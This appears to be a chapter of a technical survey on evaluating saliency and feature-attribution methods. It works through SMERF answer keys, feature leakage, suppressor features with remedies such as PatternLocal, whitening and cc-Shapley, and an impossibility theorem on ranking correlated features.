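| Small box | Letter | Large box |
| Large box | Letter | Small box |

When the label depends on a box, it is 1 if that box is present. The rules that use the letter don't assign a label to some images that have no letter, so Kim and colleagues left out those groups of images.

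To check what each network relies on, they compared groups of test images that differ in only one object. Under the large-box rule, adding the large box should always change the answer, and adding a letter never should. The networks for the two simple rules classified every new test image correctly in every group. For the other five rules, accuracy in the worst group was 90%.

This is much better evidence than high accuracy on the dogs and birds, where the animal and the background always appeared together. Lee and colleagues trust synthetic answer keys only for networks with hand-set weights. Their objection is much weaker here, because a SMERF network that used the letter in place of the large box would get many groups wrong. But the check covers only the network's answers, so it would miss a letter that slightly lowered the network's confidence without changing the answer. A small attribution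 to that letter could be faithful.

### The answer key for one conditional rule

Take the second rule in the table, where the large box is the switch. It covers ten groups, shown here with the two letters combined:

| Objects in the image | Label | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0 for A, 1 for B | Letter | None |
| Letter and small box | 0 for A, 1 for B | Letter | Small box |
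| Large box | 0 | Large box | None |
| Large box and letter | 0 | Large box | Letter |
| Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | None |
| Both boxes and letter | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |

In an image with the large box and the letter B, the label depends on the small box because the large box is present. The small box is missing, so the label is 0. Changing the B to an A has no effect, but removing the large box changes the label to 1, because the label then depends on the letter. The key therefore counts the large box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant.

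The key has some gaps. Adding a small box would also change the label to 1, so its absence matters too, but the key cannot mark that absence because the box could have been anywhere. The large box is also a less obvious answer when the letter is A, because removing either the box or the letter leaves the label at 0.

For each image, Kim and colleagues calculate the share of attribution that falls on the relevant objects and the share that falls on the irrelevant objects. A method succeeds if the relevant objects receive more than half of the total attribution. It fails through wrong focus if the irrelevant objects receive more than the relevant ones. A method that puts most of its attribution on the background may do neither.

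### One relevant object among others

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting variants. On the two simple rules, all had an average relevant share above 0.5 except gradients, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. The last two are older methods that alter how gradients pass backward through the network.

Every method's share fell as irrelevant objects came into view, although the rule had not changed and the networks were still always right. Correlation between objects can't explain the drop, because every group had the same number of training images, so seeing one object gave no information about the others.

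Only DeepLIFT with the "Rescale" rule succeeded in every group with an irrelevant object for both simple rules. The Rescale rule is one way of passing credit through a neuron.

A lower share doesn't always make a map misleading. Kim and colleagues also calculated the average attribution per pixel. Under the large-box rule, the box always had a higher average than the irrelevant objects, so a person looking at the map could still have picked out the box. Under the letter rule, a few methods sometimes gave the irrelevant objects the higher average. IoU hardly changed with the number of objects, so a tester who used only IoU would have missed the problem.

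Domeniconi and colleagues put far more irrelevant objects in their *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They also made some of the shapes very small to challenge methods that produce coarse, blurry maps.

### Several objects that decide together

Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT had done well on the simple rules, but on the five complex ones they only narrowly reached an average share of 0.5. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. The only method to succeed in every group for a complex rule was LRP-ε, a variant of LRP that adds a small constant to stabilise its divisions, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes.

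Kim and colleagues used a larger network for the complex rules because a smaller one could not learn them well enough. The difference in size could have affected the comparison, but scores also fell on the complex rules when the team repeated the experiments with two standard image networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

Correlation between the boxes may also contribute slightly. To balance the labels for the rule that requires both boxes, Kim and colleagues put three times as many training images into each group with both boxes as into each other group, which gave the boxes a correlation of 0.25.

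The rule with the large box as its switch produced some of the most uneven results. Most methods succeeded when the small box was present without the large one, so the letter decided the label. When the large box was present, with or without the small one, all of them clearly failed. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their lowest relevant share on images with the large box and the letter B, and most of them gave the letter more attribution than the box. Their success when the letter mattered is weak evidence of faithfulness, because they also highlighted the letter when it didn't matter.

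Part of this may come from how the methods define attribution. Let L, S and B equal 1 when the large box, the small box and the letter B are present, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside images with no letter, the rule is

$$f = L\,S + (1-L)\,B$$

If the eight combinations are equally likely, the average output is ½. For an image with the large box, no small box and a B, the output is 0. The exact Shapley values are −¼ for the large box, −⅜ for the missing small box and +⅛ for the letter, which add up to the difference of −½. The letter gets some credit because a B raises the expected output from ½ to ¾ when nothing else is known, even though changing the letter in this image would have no effect.

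The large box gets only a third of the total credit, so even a perfect calculation would fall short of SMERF's 0.5. If the map can't show the missing small box and leaves out its half of the credit, the large box gets two-thirds of the rest. Either way, the large box gets twice as much as the letter, so methods that favoured the letter are still wrong under this definition. The features in this example are independent, so interaction alone is enough to make definitions of attribution give different results.

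### What a single score per feature leaves out

Kim and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps of the same four images for networks trained on different rules. The maps highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule a network had learned.

A single score per feature can hide the rule even when the calculation is exact. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and explain the output when both are 1:

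| Rule | Output | Shapley value of each input | Output if one input changes to 0 | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both are 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| OR: at least one is 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | −1/4 |
| XOR: exactly one is 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/2 |

Each input has half of the total absolute attribution under all three rules, so a map of these shares would look the same for each rule. But changing one input has a different effect under each rule. The last column gives the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects, v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is different for each rule.

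In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on data built from logical rules like these. They added inputs that have no influence on the label, and expected a good method to rank every input needed to determine the label above them. In their earlier work on such data, every method they tested missed some of the relevant information, and many gave the useless inputs scores above zero. In the 2025 paper, they add scores for pairs of inputs and report that these help distinguish logical relations. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. A SMERF image has 4,096 pixels, which form more than 8 million pairs.

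### Photographs in the background

The networks that Kim and colleagues trained on photographs of baseball stadiums were still 93% to 99% accurate, so poor accuracy can't explain why scores fell further on the photographs. Backgrounds of random coloured noise also lowered the worst scores, but by less. On the photographs, scores were still lower for complex rules than for simple ones, but the gap was narrower, perhaps because scores for the simple rules had already dropped so much.

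### Feature leakage

An attribution method may attribute a prediction to an irrelevant object because the real cause sometimes appears in the same position. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied this with the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has a top and a bottom block. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and is equally likely to be in either position. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern and gives no information about the label.

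They trained two kinds of network, and both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the null block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues then trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The null block was still in view, but the gradients now highlighted only the digit. They concluded that gradients highlight the places where useful features appear in other images, and called this feature leakage. SMERF's objects also appear at random positions, so leakage may explain some of the attribution its irrelevant objects receive.

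Leakage can happen even in a small example. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, either +1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. A model that adds the first five numbers is always right. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, whichever one holds the label, so only a fifth of the attribution is at the label's position.

Shah and colleagues prove that the same pattern can arise in a neural network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. On a generalised, slightly noisy version of this data, one of the networks that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has equally large gradients wherever the label could appear and zero gradients everywhere else. When they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number data, the gradients were equal at all five positions, as the theory predicts.

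These gradients describe the model correctly, since changing any of the five numbers would change the sum. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people usually read a saliency map as showing what mattered in that particular image. Someone who saw the null block highlighted would probably conclude that the network used the square pattern. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues proposed for drawing the planted region, highlighting the null block would not be an error, because the digit can appear in either block and the region would cover both.

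Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block. Occlusion measures changes in the output directly, so its result suggests that the null block does affect the network's score a little, even if it almost never changes the answer.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training searches for small changes to the training images that make the network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. When Shah and colleagues trained networks this way on BlockMNIST, the gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The other methods improved too, except for LRP on one of the two kinds of network.

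Later measurements show a smaller improvement. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured leakage as the overall size of the Integrated Gradients scores in the null block. Leakage was 3.66 for a standard network and 2.31 after strong adversarial training, a fall of 37%. Weaker adversarial training reduced it only to 3.32. Another technique made the network much more resistant to attack but left leakage at 3.46, so robustness alone does not prevent leakage. This measure could also fall if a network's scores became smaller everywhere, because it is not the null block's share of the total.

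In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) still found a leakage of 3.60 in a standard network, and reduced it to 2.42 by editing the network's weights using a single cleaned image. They treat leakage as a fault in the network, which relies on the null block when it shouldn't. Shah and colleagues treat it mainly as a fault in the explanation, because blanking out the block left the predictions almost unchanged. Both could be partly right if the block shifts the network's score without changing its prediction.

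Kim and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also helps in SMERF. On the simple rules, it raised the average scores of gradients and SmoothGrad, in line with the BlockMNIST result. But every method still scored much lower on the complex rules than on the simple ones. Adversarial training can reduce the attribution that falls on an irrelevant object, but it did not make the methods reliable when the label depended on several objects together.

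## What happens when a feature helps the model but says nothing about the label?

In BlockMNIST, the null block carried no information about the digit, and the network's output hardly depended on it. A suppressor also carries no information about the label by itself, but the model's output does depend on it, and many attribution methods rate it as important.

### The cat on the scales

Take the earlier example of weighing a cat while holding it on bathroom scales. Let s be the cat's weight and d the person's weight, and suppose the two are independent. The model has to predict s from two features, the reading on the scales and the person's own weight:

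$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the cat's weight exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s. The best linear model therefore has weights of 1 and −1. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use the same two equations in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* and point out that anyone who reads the weights as importance would think both features contribute equally, although x₂ contains only noise.

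Suppose cats' weights are normally distributed with a mean of 4 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg, and people's weights are normally distributed with a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg. An 80 kg person holds a 5 kg cat, so x₁ = 85 and x₂ = 80. The model outputs 5, which is 1 kg above its average output.

With independent sampling, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. That gives 85 − 74 = 11 for x₁ and −(80 − 70) = −10 for x₂. They add up to 1, as they should, but 48% of the total absolute attribution goes to x₂, the suppressor.

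Conditional sampling doesn't solve the problem. If we know only x₂, our best guess for the cat is still 4 kg. If we know only x₁, which is 11 kg above average, we should put nearly all of the excess down to the person, because people's weights vary much more than cats' weights. The cat accounts for 1/(1 + 100) of the variance, so our best guess is 4 + 11/101, or about 4.11 kg. The Shapley value of x₂ is then

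$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[\,4 - 4\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,5 - 4.11\,] \approx 0.45$$

which leaves 0.55 for x₁. Other measures from the earlier two-feature example give these results:

| Measure | x₁ (scales) | x₂ (person) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley, independent sampling | 11 | −10 |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Label variance lost by dropping and refitting | 100% | 99% |
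| Correlation with the label | 0.10 | 0 |

Correlation with the label is the only measure that gives the suppressor, the person's weight, a score of zero. Dropping this feature would ruin the model, because the scale reading alone explains about 1% of the variation in the cats' weights.

In the earlier example, the model ignored the disputed feature, and independent sampling gave it no credit. Here the model uses the disputed feature and both kinds of sampling credit it, so choosing to be "true to the model" or "true to the data" doesn't decide whether it should get credit. The problem arises only because the two features share d. If x₂ were a stranger's weight, independent of the reading, the best model would ignore it. When a planted cause is independent of everything else, no other feature can cancel noise in it, so a test with such a cause can't show how a method treats suppressors.

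### The statistical association property

Statisticians have studied suppressors since at least 1941, and Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that the definitions since then partly contradict each other.

The warning about explanations came from brain imaging. As Gjølbye and colleagues recount, Stefan Haufe and others showed in 2014 that a linear model may need a large weight on a feature that contains only noise. A researcher who maps the weights could then mark a part of the brain that has nothing to do with the condition.

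Rick Wilming and colleagues turned the warning into a requirement for attribution methods in papers from 2022 and 2023. They call it the statistical association property. For a feature X and a label Y, it says

$$X \text{ independent of } Y \;\Rightarrow\; \text{importance of } X = 0$$

In the cat example, a method with this property must give the person's weight a score of zero.

Wilming and colleagues' 2022 experiments covered linear models and several popular methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. According to Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, these methods assign significant importance to suppressors. The 2023 paper analysed a two-feature problem mathematically, and Gjølbye and colleagues cite it as showing that LIME can give a suppressor a nonzero score. Shapley values gave the suppressor no credit, but Martin and Haufe say this holds only for that example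 and one particular way of approximating the values. In the cat calculation, x₂ received credit under both kinds of sampling, which is consistent with their point.

### Tetrominoes on a noisy background

XAI-TRIS extends the question to deep networks. Clark and colleagues generated images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

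| Task | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but each one scales the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match |

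Each task has three backgrounds. The white background has independent random noise in every pixel. For the correlated background, Clark and colleagues blurred the noise using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Away from the image's edges, two pixels r pixels apart then have a correlation of about exp(−r²/400), which is 0.78 at a distance of 10 pixels. The third background consists of greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

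The blurred background creates suppressors. A pixel inside the tetromino contains signal plus noise, and a pixel just outside contains nearly the same noise without the signal, so a network can subtract one from the other to remove most of the noise. The networks seem to benefit from doing this. On the linear task, they classified 88% to 90% of test images correctly with white noise but about 100% with blurred noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the blurred images.

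Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks, and a linear model for the linear task. They applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and several versions of SHAP. For comparison, they scored four maps that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors.

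One of their metrics is precision, with as many highlighted pixels as the answer key contains. The chance level varies a lot between tasks. In XOR the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5%, but a moving shape covers only 64 pixels, or 1.6%. (Slight blurring of the shapes' edges makes both regions somewhat larger.)

The other metric, earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution has to move to match the answer key. Clark and colleagues divide this distance by the image's diagonal, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. A map whose attribution is 9 pixels out of place on average therefore scores about 0.9, which makes it seem more accurate than it is.

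The attribution methods often did not score significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. An edge detector produces the same map whatever the network has learned, so its good scores can't come from faithfulness to the network. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the shapes' sharp outlines make them easy for edge detectors to find.

### The effect of correlation alone

To isolate the effect of correlation, we need to compare white and blurred backgrounds on the same task with the same signal strength. In the main XAI-TRIS experiments, only XOR allows this comparison, and its networks were at least 99.9% accurate on both backgrounds. The other tasks used different signal strengths for the two backgrounds, which could also explain a difference in scores.

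Gjølbye and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on XOR images of 8 by 8 pixels. They kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced white noise with blurred noise. Every existing method they tested got worse as the share of blurred noise rose, while their own new method remained stable. They published the results as a plot without exact values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The two ends of the range are the safest to compare, because two independent noises partly cancel when mixed in equal parts, which may make the task easier in the middle.

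XOR also exposes a weakness in the statistical association property. Each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel in either shape is associated with the label. Applied literally, the property would require a score of zero for both shapes, even though together they determine the label completely. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that the designer has connected to the label "by construction", which gives a sensible answer key but is a different rule.

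Much of this evidence comes from one research group. Haufe is an author of XAI-TRIS and of all three remedies described below, and some of the same researchers ran the 2026 watermark study. Gjølbye and Hansen work at a different university, but their paper uses the same benchmark and has Haufe as a co-author, so it is not an independent replication. The overlap matters little for the algebra, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the scores because the studies share an answer key and most of their metrics.

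### Is it a mistake to highlight a suppressor?

One objection is that the model does use x₂. If someone enters the person's weight as 90 kg instead of 80 kg, the model's estimate for the cat falls from 5 kg to −5 kg, so a score of zero for x₂ would be unfaithful. The same objection applies to XAI-TRIS. Its answer key comes from how Clark and colleagues generated the images, so a faithful map of a network that subtracts background noise would lose points for highlighting the background.

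A highlighted suppressor is a false positive only if the user wants to find features that carry information about the label, as some users do. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. An attribution method may highlight both regions, but a doctor looking for the source of the seizures needs to know that only one of them is involved. Scientists who use a model to look for genes or proteins linked to a disease also need to distinguish these two kinds of features.

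An engineer responsible for the same model needs the opposite reading. If the noise probe fails, the predictions may fail too, so a map that leaves out the probe would be dangerous. Clark and colleagues mention that part of a photograph's background can act as a suppressor by revealing the lighting, which helps a network recognise the object. Developers who plan to use the network under different lighting should want to know that it relies on the background.

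Fairness checks also need to include suppressors. For example, a hiring model might use applicants' native language to correct test scores that depend on both ability and native language. Even if native language is unrelated to ability, changing it changes the model's decision about an applicant. An auditor checking whether the model uses native language would then get the wrong answer from a method with the statistical association property.

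Martin and Haufe argue that explanations used for model debugging or scientific discovery must not give importance to statistically irrelevant features. Their argument is strong for discovery but seems much weaker for debugging. A developer might waste time on a suppressor after mistaking it for a shortcut like the timestamp, but an explanation that hid the suppressor would also hide a feature the model really depends on. It would be better to report the model's dependence on a feature and the feature's association with the label as two separate numbers.

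### PatternLocal

The remedy from 2014 replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the cat example, the output is s. Its covariance with x₁ = s + d is the variance of s, which is 1, and its covariance with x₂ = d is 0. The scores change from (1, −1) to (1, 0), so the suppressor x₂ is no longer scored as important.

PatternLocal, the new method of Gjølbye and colleagues, applies this idea to non-linear models. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as LIME's. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates the approximation's output ỹ for each. The score for feature j is

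$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where λ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate when there are few examples.

Their toy example is a version of XOR with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so the ideal model calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Take an input with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3. The gradient of that product is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor x₃ as much credit as x₁. But when we use these gradients as weights, the noise cancels:

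$$\tilde y = (s_1 + d) + 2(s_2 - d) + d = s_1 + 2s_2$$

Since d no longer appears in ỹ, the covariance between ỹ and x₃ is 0, and PatternLocal's scores are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0. This result is exact only if the features vary together near the input as they do in the whole dataset, which can fail in a narrow neighbourhood. In a simulation, the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

On the full-size XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on XOR and on moving shapes. But when the moving shapes had a blurred background, the edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better.

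Gjølbye and colleagues also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the label depends on whether the lesions have regular or irregular shapes. The table shows the average share of attribution on the lesions and the earth mover's distance, used here as an error measure, so lower is better. They calculated both for the whole map and again for only the scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

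| Method | Share, whole map | Share, above 0.9 | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.137 | 0.276 |

PatternLocal's advantage depends on the threshold and the metric. It has the smallest distance error after thresholding removes the weaker scores, but Integrated Gradients puts a much larger share of its attribution on the lesions, although its results vary widely between scans. It is also unclear how much this test involves suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues describe each lesion as replacing the brain tissue with a fixed brightness, so the lesion would contain little noise for the surrounding tissue to cancel.

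The settings for PatternLocal and LIME were chosen to make their explanations match the answer key as closely as possible on a separate set of images. A developer with real data can't do this, because real data has no answer key. PatternLocal had more settings to adjust, and several other methods had none.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, and it needs each feature to mean roughly the same thing in every example. Gjølbye and colleagues say this is reasonable for standardised medical scans but may not be for ordinary photographs.

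Besides removing credit from a feature that the model needs, the covariance can give credit to one that the model ignores. In the earlier example, the model outputs X₁ and ignores X₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance with the output is 1 for X₁ and 0.9 for X₂, so the ignored feature gets almost as much credit as the one that the model uses. Similarly, if a timestamp varied with tumours and a network relied only on the tumours, this approach could still highlight the timestamp.

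### Whitening

Because suppressors depend on correlation, researchers can also remove the correlation before training. Whitening replaces the features with linear combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Some versions keep each new feature close to one original feature, so a researcher can still draw the attributions as an image.

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five such transformations on 8-by-8-pixel XAI-TRIS images. They trained new networks on the transformed images and applied the same sixteen attribution methods. Averaged over methods and tasks, precision was lower on blurred backgrounds than on white ones. Three closely related transformations, which treat all pixels alike, brought the average nearly back to the level for white backgrounds. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial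 regression, helped less. Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in order, so its result depends on which corner it starts from. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the remaining features can't predict. The gains also varied between attribution methods and kinds of network.

The researchers then returned to the two-feature problem from 2023. The label y is −1 or +1, the first feature is y plus noise, and the second is noise alone. If the noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

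$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

With equal noise and c = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 80% as large as the other feature's, and at c = 0 it is zero. Of the five transformations, only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. Yet partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations on the images, and the three most effective left the suppressor with some weight. Clark and colleagues explain that the result for partial regression doesn't extend to problems with many features, so the mathematics doesn't account for the gains they measured.

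Even where whitening works perfectly, it changes what the scores refer to. In the cat example, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂, apart from a constant and a change of scale. This new feature already gives the cat's weight, so the new model needs nothing else, and an attribution method will give all the credit to the first column. But the subtraction now happens during data preparation, which still requires the person's weight, and an error in that weight still changes the answer.

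Whitening also requires training a new network, so it can't help explain one already trained on the original features. It removes only linear relationships. Clark and colleagues also warn that if the data contain more independent sources of signal and noise than features, whitening will mix useful and useless information, which could make the explanations worse.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe argue that no method can reliably remove the problem using only the data and the model, because it depends on what causes what. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose (G) depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast (C), on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1 or 0), and on random noise (U):

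$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes, that C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and that U has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast doesn't affect the chance of diabetes, but it affects how to interpret a glucose reading. At a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% if C was 60 but only 2% if C was 100, because the large breakfast explains the high reading.

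For the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, these probabilities give ordinary Shapley values of about +0.17 for glucose and −0.30 for carbohydrates. The values correctly add up to the fall from 15% to 2%, but a reader could easily conclude from them that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), changes how the calculation treats the other features. To score carbohydrates in the context of glucose, it imagines that someone forces glucose to be 140, rather than that we observe a value of 140. Glucose then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate gives no information about diabetes, and carbohydrates score 0. Glucose keeps its score of 0.17, since a doctor can still interpret the reading better by knowing what the patient ate. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores 0 if the causal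 graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, rules out any association between it and the label.

However, the scores of 0.17 and 0 no longer add up to the change in probability. They suggest a raised risk for a patient whose probability of diabetes is far below average, because the feature that explains the low probability has a score of 0. The scores show which features are associated with diabetes, but not why this patient's prediction is low.

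Martin and Haufe didn't test cc-Shapley on a planted-region benchmark, so any gain in accuracy can't be compared with those of the other remedies. In a simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. Body mass index is informative by itself, so it counts as a suppressor only under Martin and Haufe's broader definition. In real measurements of eight proteins, the cc-Shapley scores for two of them were closer to each protein's own association with the target than the ordinary Shapley values were. Martin and Haufe intended this, but it doesn't establish that the new scores are correct.

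The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, which usually takes expert knowledge. In one experiment with 3,000 simulated linear systems, an algorithm inferred the graph from the data, but it relied on all relationships being linear and the noise being non-normal. The method can't yet be applied to images, because the pixel in a given position has no fixed meaning that could appear in such a graph. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With eight features, each one has 2⁷ = 128 possible contexts, and the method fits two models for each context.

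Those fitted models predict the label, and the formula doesn't include the network a developer wants to check. So two networks trained on the same data would get identical cc-Shapley scores even if only one relied on the timestamp.

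## What happens when two features carry the same information?

A redundant feature predicts the label well, but the model could do without it because another feature carries nearly the same information. A suppressor, by contrast, helps the model without predicting the label.

Return to the example in which the label is X₁ and X₂ is merely correlated with it. Earlier the model used only X₁. Suppose that training instead produces a model that outputs ½X₁ + ½X₂. Its error on each input is ½(X₁ − X₂), and the variance of X₁ − X₂ is 2(1 − ρ), so its mean squared error is

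$$\tfrac14 \times 2(1-\rho) = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Suppose the label equals X₁, and a second feature, X₂, has correlation ρ with X₁. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. A model that averages the two features has a mean squared error of (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0 the error is 0.5, half of the label's variance, and any developer would notice it. At ρ = 0.99 the error is 0.005, so the model predicts the label almost perfectly with half its weight on a feature that is not the cause. A model that outputs X₂ and ignores the cause altogether has an error of only 0.02.

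A tester who treated X₁ as the sole correct answer would give a faithful method a lower score for assigning X₁ only about half of the attribution.

### Why the weights change from one training run to the next

Now add some noise with variance σ² to the label and fit a linear model to n examples by least squares. If we repeated this with fresh data, the variance of each fitted weight would be approximately

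$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_j) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Only the part of X₁ that X₂ doesn't predict helps determine the weight of X₁. That part has a variance of 1 − ρ², so it provides less information about the weight as ρ approaches 1. The table uses n = 100 and σ² = 1.

| ρ | Error of ½X₁ + ½X₂ without noise | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Chance that X₂ gets the larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
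| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 | about 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 50.3 | about 24% |

At ρ = 0.99, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.10, because an error in one weight nearly cancels the error in the other. One training set might give weights of 1.6 and −0.6, and another 0.3 and 0.7. The two models would make similar predictions, but a faithful attribution method has to explain them differently. In this example, a larger training set would make the weights more reliable, and with 10,000 examples X₂ would almost never get the larger weight.

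### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, turns this instability into a theorem about rankings of features. It uses three definitions. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

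The theorem assumes what the preprint calls the Rashomon property, named after the effect described earlier. For any two features in a correlated group, one model attributes more to the first and another attributes more to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. Since one of the models has the opposite order, the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

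The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that two models rank the features in opposite orders. It doesn't use correlation, so it would apply equally to two independent features ranked this way. The result matters only if ordinary training produces such models, and the preprint argues that it must when features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each order should come up half the time.

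That is a much stronger condition than correlation. X₁ and X₂ in the example above are not interchangeable because the label is X₁, so with enough data least squares would always rank X₁ first. The preprint's abstract therefore goes too far when it describes the ranking of any collinear pair as a coin flip. Its own experiments contradict this. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the researchers found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and the order was stable in all three because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

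The preprint also predicts how unequal the attributions will be in gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree uses takes most of the signal they share. The predicted ratio between their attributions is 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. When the researchers counted how often trees of different depths used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems fair, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

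### Fifty models of the same tumours

The main demonstration uses a public breast-cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features that describe cell nuclei. The researchers trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order reversed in 48% of comparisons, and the theoretical maximum is about 50%.

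The 48% flip rate may be less like a coin flip than it sounds, because *The Attribution Impossibility* uses "flip rate" for both the share of pairs of models that disagree and the share of models with the less common order. In the first sense, 48% could come from a clear majority, with 31 models having one order and 19 the other. In the second, the split would be 26 to 24. Perimeter averaged 0.940 across all 50 models and area averaged 0.901, so the two do seem close.

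Each of the 50 models also had its own split into training and test data, which adds variation. When the researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the number of unstable pairs (those whose order reversed more than 10% of the time) fell from 162 to 102 out of 435, so most of the instability remained. It does require some source of randomness, because XGBoost gave the same ranking for every seed when they switched off the random sampling of rows and columns.

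The reversals came from differences between the models, not from SHAP's sampling noise. The researchers checked this with neural networks, for which the SHAP calculation is approximate. Across 20 networks, perimeter and area had a flip rate of 40%. When the researchers repeated the calculation 20 times on one network, the order of these two features never changed.

The three researchers, who describe themselves as independent, verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. They also repeated the breast-cancer experiment with two other boosting programs and found 183 and 160 unstable pairs. Because the same team ran these repeats on the same data, the results rule out little beyond a quirk of XGBoost.

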